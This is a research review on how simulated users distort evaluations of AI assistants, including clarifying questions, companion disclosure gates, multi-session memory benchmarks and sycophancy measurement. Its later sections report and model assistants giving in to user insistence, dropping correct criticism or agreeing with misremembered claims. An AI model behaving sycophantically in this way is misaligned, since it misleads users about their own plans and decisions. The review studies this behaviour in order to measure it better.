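The datasets researchers use to build more realistic simulators have their own problems. *An In-depth Investigation of User Response Simulation for Conversational Search* (2023) examined clarifying questions and answers written by crowdworkers. Many workers answered "I don't know" or said the question wasn't related to the search. Some added useful details to a "yes" or "no" and others didn't, and neither their aim, their query nor the question predicted which they would do. However, *Analysing the Effect of Clarifying Questions on Document Ranking in Conversational Search* (2020)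 points out that crowdworkers for one such dataset were told to write "I don't know" if their task materials didn't cover the question. A simulator trained on those answers would learn to respond "I don't know" when the materials didn't cover a question, which isn't necessarily when a real user would be unsure.

Many people don't answer clarifying questions at all. When a search engine shows one above its results, users can ignore it. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of the field, also describes research on online discussions in which some clarifying questions got no answer and some were answered by someone other than the original poster. A simulation with one user and one assistant leaves out answers from other people, although in a shared project a colleague may well supply the missing fact.

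Questions can also reveal an ambiguity the user hadn't noticed. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) studied 74.6 million occasions when Bing displayed a clarifying question with clickable answers. When Bing asked which version of Windows people meant, Windows 10 got more than ten times as many clicks as the other versions. Zamani and colleagues suggest that these users had assumed one meaning and realised only after sending their query that it was ambiguous. Specific questions attracted far more clicks than general ones such as "What would you like to know about this?" The paper reports all click rates relative to the average, so they don't show how many people ignored the questions.

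A simulated user can't easily work out what it wants by answering a clarifying question. If its prompt says "Windows 10", it only has to repeat that detail. If its prompt doesn't mention a Windows version, it has to invent one or say that it doesn't know.

### Tasks with missing requirements

Several benchmarks now withhold part of a task to see whether the assistant asks for it. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write vague summaries of 500 well-described software bugs. Six models tried to fix the bugs in three settings: with the full description, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user who had the full description and whom they had to question.

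Asking questions helped every model. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate in the third setting was 89% of its rate with the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 54%. Asking more questions didn't always yield more information. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six per bug and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but they obtained similar amounts of information because Claude tended to explore the code first and ask only about what it couldn't find there.

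The models almost never asked questions unless told to. In a separate test, they received either a bug's full description or its summary and could choose whether to ask. Even when the prompt said that questions were critical to success, Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions about 18% of the summarized bugs, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. Questions are also rare in real use. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns in the coding logs that Baumann and colleagues collected.

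Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that their simulated user is not meant to imitate real people and may be more cooperative than they are. It says "I don't have that information" when the bug description lacks the answer, which prevents it from inventing facts. But it also has the names of the files that need to change, which many people who report a bug don't know. Claude Sonnet 3.5 fixed 59.5% of the bugs for which it obtained file locations and 37.9% of the others. The two sets of bugs may have differed in difficulty, so the locations may not explain the whole gap, but at least some of the fixes probably depended on an unusually well-informed user.

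The summaries are also vaguer than what people write. Real bug reports that lack necessary information still tend to contain error messages, code fragments and other concrete details, which GPT-4o's summaries mostly left out. The benchmark therefore probably overstates how much an assistant needs to ask, as well as how good the answers will be.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) makes the simulated user less forthcoming. It converts 75 coding tasks into conversations and compares two simulators. One is neutral and explains its requirements when the agent asks for them. The other imitates the "expert nitpicker", the most common type of user in Baumann and colleagues' logs. This simulator starts with a brief request, inspects the agent's code and raises its remaining requirements one at a time.

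| Tasks completed | Full instructions | Neutral user | Nitpicking user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

The average success rate falls from 34.9% with full instructions to 22.9% with the neutral user and 19.5% with the nitpicking one. Most of the drop therefore comes from having to work through a conversation, and relatively little from the user's manner. Each figure is a single run of 75 tasks, so a difference of four points is only three tasks. The model playing the nitpicking user also mattered, since Opus 4.8's success rate as the agent rose from 22.7% to 30.7% when GPT-5.5 replaced Opus 4.7 in that role.

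The neutral user can be unrealistic. In one published example, it gave the whole specification in its first message, approved the agent's plan with one small correction, and then wrote "Looks good, ship it." The nitpicker raised four further requirements after seeing the code, much as a real developer did in a comparable session. But the nitpicker's prompt also contains a complete specification, so it reveals its requirements gradually without having to work them out, and it can't change them after seeing the code.

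Simulated users can also withhold too much information. When a model labeled why attempts had failed, about 12% of its labels were for cases where the simulated user never mentioned a requirement that the final tests checked. No assistant could reliably have passed those tests, so some of the apparent difficulty of working with a reticent user comes from simulator error.

### The need for a question and the cost of asking

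When simulated users front-load information, clarifying questions look less necessary than they are. Because simulated users never lose patience, the questions also look like less of a burden than they would be to real people. A simple calculation shows how large both distortions can be.

Take an invented task with four requirements, all of which the assistant must know to succeed. The user volunteers each one with probability *p*. If the assistant asks about a requirement that the user left out, it obtains the right answer with probability 0.9. An assistant that never asks succeeds with probability

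p⁴

and one that asks about every requirement succeeds with probability

[ p + 0.9(1 − p) ]⁴

A simulated user that front-loads might have a *p* of 0.9. The assistant that never asks then succeeds 66% of the time, and the one that asks succeeds 96% of the time. With more reticent people, for whom *p* is 0.5, the rates fall to 6% and 81%. A developer who tested only with the simulated user would think the assistant that never asks was decent but could be somewhat better, when it would fail 94% of the time with these people.

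Now suppose that the user leaves with probability *q* after each question. An assistant that asks all four questions succeeds with probability

(1 − q)⁴ [ p + 0.9(1 − p) ]⁴

| | Never asks | Asks, nobody leaves | Asks, 5% leave after each question | Asks, 15% leave after each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, *p* = 0.9 | 66% | 96% | 78% | 50% |
| People, *p* = 0.5 | 6% | 81% | 66% | 43% |

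Asking stops paying when *q* exceeds

1 − p / (0.9 + 0.1p)

This is about 9% for users who volunteer nearly everything and 47% for users who volunteer half. The two distortions therefore have opposite effects, since front-loading makes the assistant that never asks look better than it is and endless patience flatters the one that always asks. Correcting only one of them can make the conclusion worse. If a developer made the front-loading simulator's users realistically impatient, so that 15% left after each question, the test would favour never asking, even though an assistant that asks would still serve real users far better.

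The calculation assumes that the assistant can't tell which requirements are missing. If it could, and asked only about those, asking would always be worthwhile in this example, because the task would fail anyway without the missing requirement. Whether asking is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how well the assistant recognises what is missing, and the models in *Ambig-SWE* had trouble recognising incomplete descriptions.

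The 0.9 figure for a good answer may also be too high. At 0.75, close to the accuracy Zou and colleagues observed, the assistant that asks would succeed with 59% of the reticent users instead of 81%, even if nobody left.

Their study also allows a very rough estimate of *q*. If the participants who stopped because of tiredness or irrelevant questions had been equally likely to stop after each question, up to the median number, the rate would be about 3% per question in the first group and 6% in the second. The participants were paid and took an average of six or seven seconds to answer, so other users may be less patient. Rahmani, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* that badly worded questions can frustrate and confuse people.

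A question can also take up a user's time without making them leave. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study of an assistant that offered unprompted suggestions, the number of active users fell from 18 to 8. Suggestions are not clarifying questions, and the developers may have had other reasons for stopping. But a simulated user has no other work to interrupt, so it can't reproduce the recovery time or the drop in active users.

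### Less scrutiny after a question

Answering questions may also make people less careful with the assistant's reply. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip, each with three firm requirements. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, each with two possible answers, and the rest went straight to the assistant's recommendation. Two of each participant's three recommendations broke one of the requirements.

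People who had answered clarifying questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading the recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for those who had not. They accepted 60% of recommendations unchanged, compared with 46%, and 52% of flawed recommendations, compared with 39%. They also felt better understood, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher.

Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the recommendations followed preferences that participants had just expressed, while participants who answered no questions got options chosen at random. People accepted 60% of recommendations whose flaw concerned a topic they had answered a question about, and 43% of those whose flaw concerned the other topic. This difference is harder to interpret because the part about the other topic ignored their preferences, which gave them another reason to reject it.

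Even so, participants correctly described the flaw in only 23% of the recommendations in the first case and 37% in the second. A preference for a different option doesn't directly explain why fewer people would point out a broken requirement. It may have had an indirect effect, by leading people to write a complaint in which they also mentioned the flaw.

Zheng and colleagues did not test simulated users. A simulator that compares each reply with the requirements in its prompt may check just as carefully after answering two clarifying questions as after answering none. A test with such a simulator would include the benefit of better information but miss people's reduced scrutiny. This matters for sycophancy because an assistant that asks questions might face fewer objections from people than from simulated users, and people might leave more of its mistakes unchallenged.

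### Releasing information in stages

Making a simulated user's answers depend on how the assistant behaves can keep the assistant from succeeding just by asking a lot of questions. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark for AI companions, introduced a simulated user that does this with a "disclosure gate". *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, September 2026) gives the full rules and reports what happens when parts of them are removed.

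Each simulated person has a list of things they might say, sorted into surface facts, feelings and deep vulnerabilities. One woman's parents keep pressing her to marry, which she mentions at once. She does want company, but jokes about it until she feels heard. Her deepest fear is that nobody will ever want her, which she may never reveal. The gate has five levels:

- 0, the opening of the conversation
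- 1, a relevant question or a natural turn in the topic
- 2, the user feels heard
- 3, the user feels safe
- 4, the assistant has earned deep trust

At levels 0 and 1, the simulated user may share only surface facts. At levels 2 and 3 it may also share feelings, and at level 4 it may share anything. It doesn't have to share what a level permits. The level changes after each of the assistant's messages.

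| What the assistant does | New level |
|---|---|
| Accurately reflects what the user feels | Rises to 2 if lower |
| Continues to listen without judging or pushing | Rises to 3, but only from 2 |
| Stays steady after a painful disclosure | Rises to 4, but only from 3 |
| Maintains the existing warmth | No change |
| Rushes to give advice | No change |
| Replies blandly | Falls to 1 if higher |
| Touches one of the user's sore points | Falls by 1 |
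| Judges or lectures | Falls by 1 |

After either of the last two, the user also becomes guarded and may change the subject or reply "it's nothing". Trust is slower to rebuild than to lose because only the steps up require a condition to be met.

No behaviour in the table moves the user from level 0 to level 1, so a question alone never unlocks anything. Practical questions count as bland under the instructions for labelling the assistant's messages. A practical question would therefore drop a trusting user from level 4 to level 1, while a lecture would drop them only to level 3. Liu, He and colleagues acknowledge that the rule about bland replies comes from neither theory nor data. The gate does penalise questions, but the researchers chose the size of the penalty.

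A program used these rules to control invented conversations, and the simulator learned the pattern by training on those conversations and real ones. It doesn't run the rules as a program during a test. After the test, a judge model labels the assistant's messages, and a program replays the rules to check whether the user spoke too soon. The program applies the rules exactly, but it relies on the judge's labels, which a second model matched only 50.9% of the time.

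Training made disclosure depend more on the assistant's sensitivity. With the three layers numbered 0 to 2, the average difference in depth between conversations with a sympathetic assistant and an insensitive one rose from 0.20 before training to 0.66 after it.

To find out whether the gate affects the benchmark's results, Liu, He and colleagues trained versions of the simulator without the information about which gate each item was behind. They tested the same 12 assistants with each version and compared the rankings and scores with those from the original simulator.

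| Simulator | Correlation with the original ranking | Change in the assistants' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Original simulator, run again | 0.986 | Used as the baseline for noise |
| Large model, with gate information | 0.993 | None detected |
| Large model, without gate information | 0.888 | None detected |
| Small model, with gate information | 0.853 | None detected |
| Small model, without gate information | 0.923 | Not tested directly |
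| GPT-5.1, prompted but not trained | 0.972 | All 12 rose, by an average of 0.52 points |

Removing the gate information moved some assistants by up to three places in the ranking relative to the intact model of the same size, while running the original simulator again moved none by more than one. Liu, He and colleagues conclude that the gate is essential to the results, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With the small model, removing the information brought the ranking closer to the original, and the intact small model moved an assistant by as many as five places. The noise baseline also came from running one simulator twice, not from training it twice, so some of the movement might be ordinary variation between trained models. The results for GPT-5.1 are clearer. It preserved the ranking well but raised every score, which a check of rankings alone would have missed.

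### Fitted to people or to theory?

Agreement with the original simulator can't show that the gate is realistic, because that simulator isn't a human standard either. The gate's structure comes from research on how therapists damage and repair trust, and from social penetration theory, which holds that people gradually reveal more intimate things as a relationship develops.

Comparing the training data confirms that the simulated users did not learn the gate from people. Liu, He and colleagues measured how much more often simulated users shared feelings or deeper material with a sympathetic assistant than with an insensitive one. The difference was 61 percentage points after training on invented conversations alone, 52 after training on both kinds and only 8 after training on real conversations alone. However, raters judged the companion's behaviour to be good in only 2.28% of the real conversations,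 so the data contained few examples of what people do when an AI listens well. The result therefore doesn't prove that real people ignore how a companion behaves.

Liu, He and colleagues also checked the rules against 999 real conversations in Chinese. People tended to reveal deeper material after a gate had opened under the rules, and this tendency was stronger than when the researchers shuffled the order of the companion's actions. But how often the companion earned trust didn't reliably predict how deep the user's disclosures eventually became. When separate calls to the judge model labelled the companion and the user, an apparent link between the two shrank from 0.49 to 0.15 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

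The researchers describe the gate as a specification, not a model of how people disclose. They note that some people open up more readily to a machine than to a person, which the gate doesn't represent. Their simulator reached the deepest layer in 20% of conversations, while two groups of real users did so in 31% and 37%. The gap is uncertain because the real sample included only people with something deep to disclose. Still, the gate may have replaced a simulated user that discloses too much with one that discloses too little.

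Gating for ordinary tasks would need conditions other than trust and empathy. The organiser of the fete leaves out the number of chairs because they haven't worked it out, not because they distrust the assistant. Such details might emerge when they see a draft plan, measure the hall or ask the caterer. Liu, He and colleagues sketch gates for other domains but have not tested them.

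## What changes when the collaboration lasts many sessions

The organiser of the fete measures the hall and rings the caterer between conversations, so a simulated organiser needs a way to carry the results into the next session. The usual method is a written record of the user's persona, goals and past events. The simulator reads the record before each session, and a program or a language model updates it afterwards.

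### Keeping a record of the user

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) uses such a record in Memora, a test of assistants' long-term memory. Its ten invented professionals, including designers and researchers, each have preferences, activities and goals. A program plans each person's sessions over a week, a month or a quarter, and saves the full record before and after every session. The plan may, for instance, have someone gradually tire of a favourite film director. Language models then turn each planned session into a conversation of about 16 turns. In the quarterly version, each person has an average of 1,991 sessions, during which the program adds to, updates or deletes from the record 1,171 times.

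In Memora, the assistant under test never speaks to the simulated users. It receives the finished conversations and answers questions about them, such as which film to recommend now. In one case, a user had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction, and the assistant still recommended a historical biography. Memora can detect that mistake, but it can't show an assistant influencing a user for the worse, because the program fixes every change in the user before the models write the conversations.

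*MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses a simulated user that responds to the assistant. It contains 161 service tasks, such as reservations and orders, that depend on what happened in earlier sessions. People wrote the tasks and role-played the earlier sessions. During the test, the model Qwen3.6-35B plays the user, with a profile, goals and access to everything both sides have said. The most consistent assistant completed 78% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 48% in all three. Assistants often failed because they relied too heavily on the history, for example by not checking a customer's current membership benefits.

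Both teams used people to check their benchmarks, but not to check whether the simulated users were realistic. For Memora, three language models had to approve each conversation, and people compared a random 5% with the record. The researchers rejected the whole batch if people found an inconsistency. People also agreed with 88.3% of the judge models' grading decisions. For *MOMENTO*, people verified that each task was correct and feasible. Merin and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users don't always behave realistically and leave tests with real people to future work.

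Uddin and colleagues argue that real users would be harder for assistants than simulated ones, so an assistant that fails Memora is unlikely to work well in real use. This is reasonable for memory, because real users drop hints and contradict themselves, which makes them harder to keep track of. The argument doesn't extend to sycophancy, because simulated users can make an assistant look more or less sycophantic than it would be with people.

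A newer simulator, E2Sim, tracks both the user's changing state and a shared environment that responds to the user's actions. Over 60 simulated days, it produced more chains of events that the study's evaluator judged meaningful, and fewer near-identical actions, than four simpler methods (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *E2Sim*). But a simulated life can be coherent and varied without resembling a real one. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) warn in *Long-term Measurements*, a position paper from Google, that most current simulators cover only a few sessions and that longer simulations tend to drift into unrealistic scenarios.

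### What the record leaves out

Records like these usually omit several things that could affect a long collaboration:

- forgetting
- the time between sessions
- learning how the assistant tends to fail
- trust that grows or fades
- habit
- dropout
- a real stake in the project

Most of the human evidence comes from studies that followed chatbot users for weeks or months. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and MIT in which people talked to GPT-4o every day, by text or in one of two voice styles. The researchers gave some participants personal topics and others impersonal ones, and let the rest choose.

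*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by researchers from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They steered the activations of Llama 3.1 70B to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to "relationship-seeking", meaning the assistant expressed emotions, joked and showed a personal interest in the user. The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, mentioned earlier, assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, a service offering chatbot characters, and followed up with them about a year later.

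| Study | Participants | Length | Use of the chatbot | Stayed to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 | Four weeks | At least five minutes a day | 38.6% |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | Four weeks | Five to ten minutes each weekday | 89% |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | Three weeks | 12 sessions of 7 to 20 turns | 84.3% of those with a chatbot |
| *Living with AI Companions* | 1,182 | About a year | As they liked | 37.1% |

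If participants had left at a steady rate, the UK trial would have lost about 3% per week and the OpenAI and MIT trial about 21%. The second figure is higher partly because Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who missed three days in a row or averaged fewer than ten messages per session. Excluding such people makes sense in a study of chatbot use, but a realistic simulated population should include them.

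Participants also stayed in the trials because they were paid, including $100 for completing all four weeks of the OpenAI and MIT trial. The Character.AI survey gives a better idea of how often people choose to stop using chatbots. Of the 439 people who answered the second survey, 108 no longer used chatbots at all. The true share could be higher, since people who had lost interest in chatbots may have been less likely to answer.

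### Liking, trust and habit

In the UK trial, a friendly manner became less appealing with time. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones after the first session, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. A single-session test would have missed this decline. Participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points per week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

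Participants in the UK trial felt less understood over time, with their ratings falling by 1.7 points per week. But Ibrahim and colleagues found small increases with both the sycophantic and the neutral assistant, even though neither remembered earlier sessions. The increase was steeper with the sycophantic one. Participants' mood and certainty after each session stayed flat or fell slightly.

The two trials used different assistants and topics, and the UK measure also covered whether people felt connected to the assistant, so the results may not conflict. But they suggest that researchers shouldn't program simulated users to feel steadily closer to any assistant they keep using.

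Kirk and colleagues also found that participants differed in how their liking for the assistant and their sadness at the end of conversations changed over time. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the assistant more without growing sadder, and 23% grew sadder while liking it less.

Participants reported their sadness only once a week, so chance probably put many people in the wrong group. The difference between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one additional person ended up in the last group. A simulator that gave every user the average trend would miss this group.

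As users gain experience with a coding agent, they can trust it more and also interrupt it more often. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Anthropic studied people who used its agent Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The interruption rate also rose, from about 5% to 9%. Experienced users may approve fewer steps in advance because they have learned when to step in. If a simulator used a single trust setting that increased automatic approval and reduced interruptions, it could not reproduce both changes.

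Users also seem to learn how to get better results. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that experienced Claude users succeeded about 4 percentage points more often than newcomers, after adjustment for the task, the model and the user's country. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) suggests that long-standing users have developed habits and strategies that help. The gap could also arise because people who got poor results stopped using Claude. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so users may also have learned to write requests that it rates well. A simulated user whose skill never changes can't reproduce this modest effect.

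The evidence on habit is mixed. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, average use stayed close to 5.3 minutes a day for four weeks, but participants had instructions to chat for at least five, so the average is weak evidence of what they would have done by choice. The range of individual averages, from 1 to almost 28 minutes, is more informative. Memora's quarterly schedule gives every persona about 22 sessions a day, which few people are likely to match.

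At the end of the UK trial, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to the assistant, and 44% did. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate group who had only one session. Kirk and colleagues did not assign people randomly to the two groups, so repeated use may not be the only reason for the difference.

People vary their behavior even when they have stable habits, and a simulated user with a fixed persona may vary too little across sessions. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that people's messages differed more from one topic to another than their simulated twins' messages did. This suggests a similar problem in long collaborations, though the study compared four topics, not sessions spread over weeks.

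### Time, forgetting and stakes

Elapsed time can change the meaning of a conversation. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions signs of poor mental health ten times. In one conversation, this might be curiosity, but once a week for ten weeks, it could indicate a serious problem, even though the amount of text might be the same. They also cite evidence that language models often reason poorly about time, so adding dates to a simulated user's record would not guarantee that the simulator acts as though ten weeks have passed.

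The UK researchers found that after a month of regular use, people with relationship-seeking versions were 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than people with relationship-avoiding ones. Among people who had a single session and returned a month later, the difference was 1.3 points, which could easily be chance. Either one session had little effect or the effect wore off. A simulator that permanently recorded "enjoys AI companionship" after the first session would not reproduce this result.

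These studies followed participants' feelings and chatbot use, and offer no direct evidence on how much people forget. But forgetting could easily affect a test of sycophancy. Suppose someone writing a grant application returns after two weeks and sincerely insists that the assistant recommended a larger budget, when it recommended a smaller one. A sycophantic assistant might apologise and agree. The simulated user in *MOMENTO* can look up the earlier conversation, so it is unlikely to misremember the advice. It can also notice when the assistant contradicts its earlier advice, which a person might miss.

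Evidence on real stakes is equally thin, because no trial centred on a long project that participants needed to finish. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest by asking people about potentially unwise decisions in their own lives, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Those who talked to the sycophantic assistant reported stronger intentions to follow its advice. A simulated user never has to live with such a decision, and in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery had less effect when the conflict was real.

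### How small errors compound

Each update to a record builds on the last, so errors can accumulate. If 1% of sessions added a false detail that was never corrected, 11% of simulated users would have at least one false detail after 12 sessions. After 155 sessions, the average for Memora's one-week version, 79% would. Memora's checks should keep its error rate down, but if only one conversation in a set is faulty, a 5% sample will miss it 95% of the time.

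Errors in behaviour can accumulate even without a written record. Kim and colleagues point out that when a simulator replays a session, it builds each reply on its own earlier replies instead of the real user's. They therefore tested simulators on three replies in a row as well as on single replies.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Let U_t and A_t be the amounts by which the user's and the assistant's sycophancy exceed their normal levels at turn *t*. Suppose, using invented coefficients, that at each turn each side keeps 0.8 of its last value and adds 0.15 of the other's.

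U_{t+1} = 0.8 U_t + 0.15 A_t

A_{t+1} = 0.8 A_t + 0.15 U_t

If something raises both sides by one point, both will be 0.95 points above normal on the next turn. After 20 turns, 36% of the disturbance remains (0.95²⁰).

Now reverse one sign, so that the assistant becomes less sycophantic when the user becomes more so:

A_{t+1} = 0.8 A_t − 0.15 U_t

The overall size of the disturbance, √(U² + A²), then shrinks each turn by a factor of

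√(0.8² + 0.15²) = 0.814

After 20 turns, 1.6% (0.814²⁰) remains. If people behaved as in the first case and simulated users as in the second, a test with simulated users would make a lasting problem look brief. This worry has empirical support, because the assistants in PRISM-X reacted in opposite directions to sycophancy from people and from their simulated twins.

The size of the coefficients matters as well as the sign. In the first version of the model, if each side gained 0.10 of the other's value instead of 0.15, only 12% of the disturbance would remain after 20 turns. If each side gained 0.20, the disturbance would never fade. An error of 0.05 in a simulator would be too small to notice in a short conversation but could greatly change the predicted course of a long one.

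A constant error is more damaging than a single disturbance. Suppose a simulated user adds 0.1 points of unrealistic flattery on every turn. In the first version of the model, the assistant's sycophancy eventually settles 0.86 points too high. In the version with the sign reversed, it settles 0.24 points too low. A researcher who knew only that the simulated user flattered the assistant too much couldn't tell whether the assistant's score was too high or too low.

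Actual conversations may be more stable than this. PRISM-X measured much weaker links between people and assistants, and with links that weak, only about 1% of a disturbance would remain after five rounds. But those measurements come from short conversations, and the strength of the links may change in longer ones, since a model playing the user keeps to the role less well as the conversation goes on.

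### No direct comparison yet

Searches of research papers posted since June 2025 found no study that put people and simulated users through the same series of sessions and compared how they changed. An older or less visible study may exist.

Recent comparisons still treat each session separately. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou and colleagues compare six simulators on the same 351 real sessions. *UXBench Pro* (2026) has a simulator take over from the real user partway through each of 150 sessions, then compares its messages with what the user wrote. Some takeovers come late in the session, which tests whether the simulator can continue a conversation, but not whether it would behave like the same person in a session the following week.

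One reason for the gap is a shortage of long records from real users. Private companies own most of them, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses simulation to test assistants that offer mental health support, describes the privacy problems of collecting more. The paper also recommends basing simulated users on a large and diverse set of people. But adding detail to a persona doesn't necessarily help. In that study, including the user's health literacy changed the assistant's style but made no significant difference to the measured outcomes.

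Ibrahim and colleagues have already published the human data needed for a comparison, so researchers could give simulated users the same 12 sessions with the same assistants and questionnaires. They could then check whether the simulated users also reported feeling increasingly understood while their ratings of mood and certainty stayed flat. If the simulated users could quit, researchers could also check whether about 16% failed to finish, as happened with people.

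## Measuring sycophancy across sessions

Until someone makes that comparison, arithmetic can at least show how an unrealistic user would distort a measurement of sycophancy. Suppose an assistant has correctly pointed out a flaw in the user's plan. The user then makes one of several moves, such as carrying on without comment or insisting that the plan is sound. If move *k* accounts for a share f_k of all moves, and the assistant gives in to it by dropping its criticism with probability g_k, the measured rate of sycophancy is

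R = Σ_k f_k g_k

A simulator can get either factor wrong. If it rarely insists, f_k is wrong. If it insists as often as people do but in an unnatural way, for example by sobbing or by apologising for the trouble, g_k may be wrong, because the assistant may react differently than it would to a person. With *s* for the simulator and *p* for people, the total error splits exactly into these two parts:

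R_s − R_p = Σ_k (f_{k,s} − f_{k,p}) g_{k,p} + Σ_k f_{k,s} (g_{k,s} − g_{k,p})

Most comparisons of people and simulated users look at the frequencies, such as how often each objects. PRISM-X gives reason to worry about g_k as well, because its assistants became more sycophantic after a sycophantic message from a person but less sycophantic after one from a simulated twin.

### A ranking that reverses

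In a hypothetical case with three moves and two assistants, the simulated users accept criticism and move on, much as role-played simulators tend to.

| | No challenge | Mild doubt | Insistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's moves | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Share of simulated users' moves | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| How often assistant A gives in | 2% | 20% | 60% |
| How often assistant B gives in | 8% | 15% | 20% |

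With people, assistant A's rate is

0.60 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% + 0.15 × 60% = 15.2%

and assistant B's is 11.6%. In simulation, A scores 4.2% and B scores 8.8%. A developer who relied on the simulator would therefore release A, the more sycophantic assistant with people.

Each assistant responds to each move exactly as it would with people, so the simulator makes no error in g_k here. The whole error comes from how often simulated users make each move. Of the 11 points that A gains in simulation, 8.4 come from the missing insistence. Getting the frequency of insistence roughly right would be enough to fix the ranking. If simulated users expressed mild doubt as often as people do, they would need to insist only about 7% of the time for A to rank as the worse assistant.

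The reversal is possible because A gives in under pressure, while B sometimes drops its criticism when nobody has disputed it. If one assistant gave in more often than the other to every move, no mixture of moves could reverse their order. Researchers can check this by reporting the rate for each move as well as the total. Separate rates are also easier to apply to other settings, since the frequency of pushback in real logs varies so much between them.

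### Twelve sessions instead of one

Over many sessions, the result also depends on whether the same people insist every time. Suppose the exchange above occurs once in each of 12 sessions, and a researcher wants to know what share of users will see the assistant give in at least once.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate per session | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| Users affected, if each person's moves vary at random | 86% | 77% |
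| Users affected, if each person always makes the same move | 51% | 73% |

If people have fixed habits, the 15% who always insist will see A give in about seven times each, while most of those who never challenge it won't see it give in at all. B's failures are spread much more evenly across people. A has the higher average rate whether or not habits are fixed, but if they are, its failures affect fewer people than B's.

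Real people probably fall between these extremes. A simulator that draws a new personality for every session would produce the middle row of the table, and one that follows a rigid persona would produce the bottom row.

The rates at which an assistant gives in may also change during the collaboration. By the tenth session, the assistant may have a long transcript or a memory profile (a stored summary of the user from earlier conversations), and either could make it more likely to agree. The full calculation therefore needs a separate f_k and g_k for each session, and both may depend on everything that happened before.

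### Three simulators with the same plan

Researchers can check a sycophancy test by changing the simulated user and seeing whether the result changes. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) did this in *FIGS*, using a benchmark of 500 scenarios, each with five user messages and five replies. In their scoring example, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants help writing a complaint, but has no evidence of intent. An assistant that eventually calls the delay deliberate fails on sycophancy. One that corrects the complaint but ignores the lead's frustration fails on a second measure, calibrated validation, which covers whether the assistant acknowledges the user's feelings accurately and leaves decisions to them.

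The researchers tested three assistants with three simulators of increasing strength: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 26B and GPT-6 Astra. Each figure below is the share of 100 conversations that failed.

| Assistant | Sycophancy: DeepSeek | Sycophancy: Gemma | Sycophancy: Astra | Validation: DeepSeek | Validation: Gemma | Validation: Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42% | 38% | 42% | 17% | 25% | 42% |
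| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67% | 70% | 72% | 40% | 54% | 63% |
| GLM 5.3 | 57% | 62% | 64% | 10% | 12% | 31% |

Sycophancy rates barely changed, and the differences are well within the sampling error of about ten points either way. Validation failures were 21 to 25 points higher with the strongest simulator than with the weakest, although the three assistants ranked in the same order. The assistants in the validation test were told to put accuracy first, which made coldness more common to begin with.

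Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that sycophancy rates don't depend on the simulator. But all three simulators followed the same written plan, which set out what the user would raise and how they would apply pressure over the five messages. They were also told never to back down just because the assistant sounded confident. The plan largely fixed how often each move occurred, so the comparison mainly tested whether the three models' different wording changed how often the assistants gave in, and found that it didn't. The result doesn't show what would happen if the simulators weren't instructed to object, which role-played simulators seldom do without such instructions.

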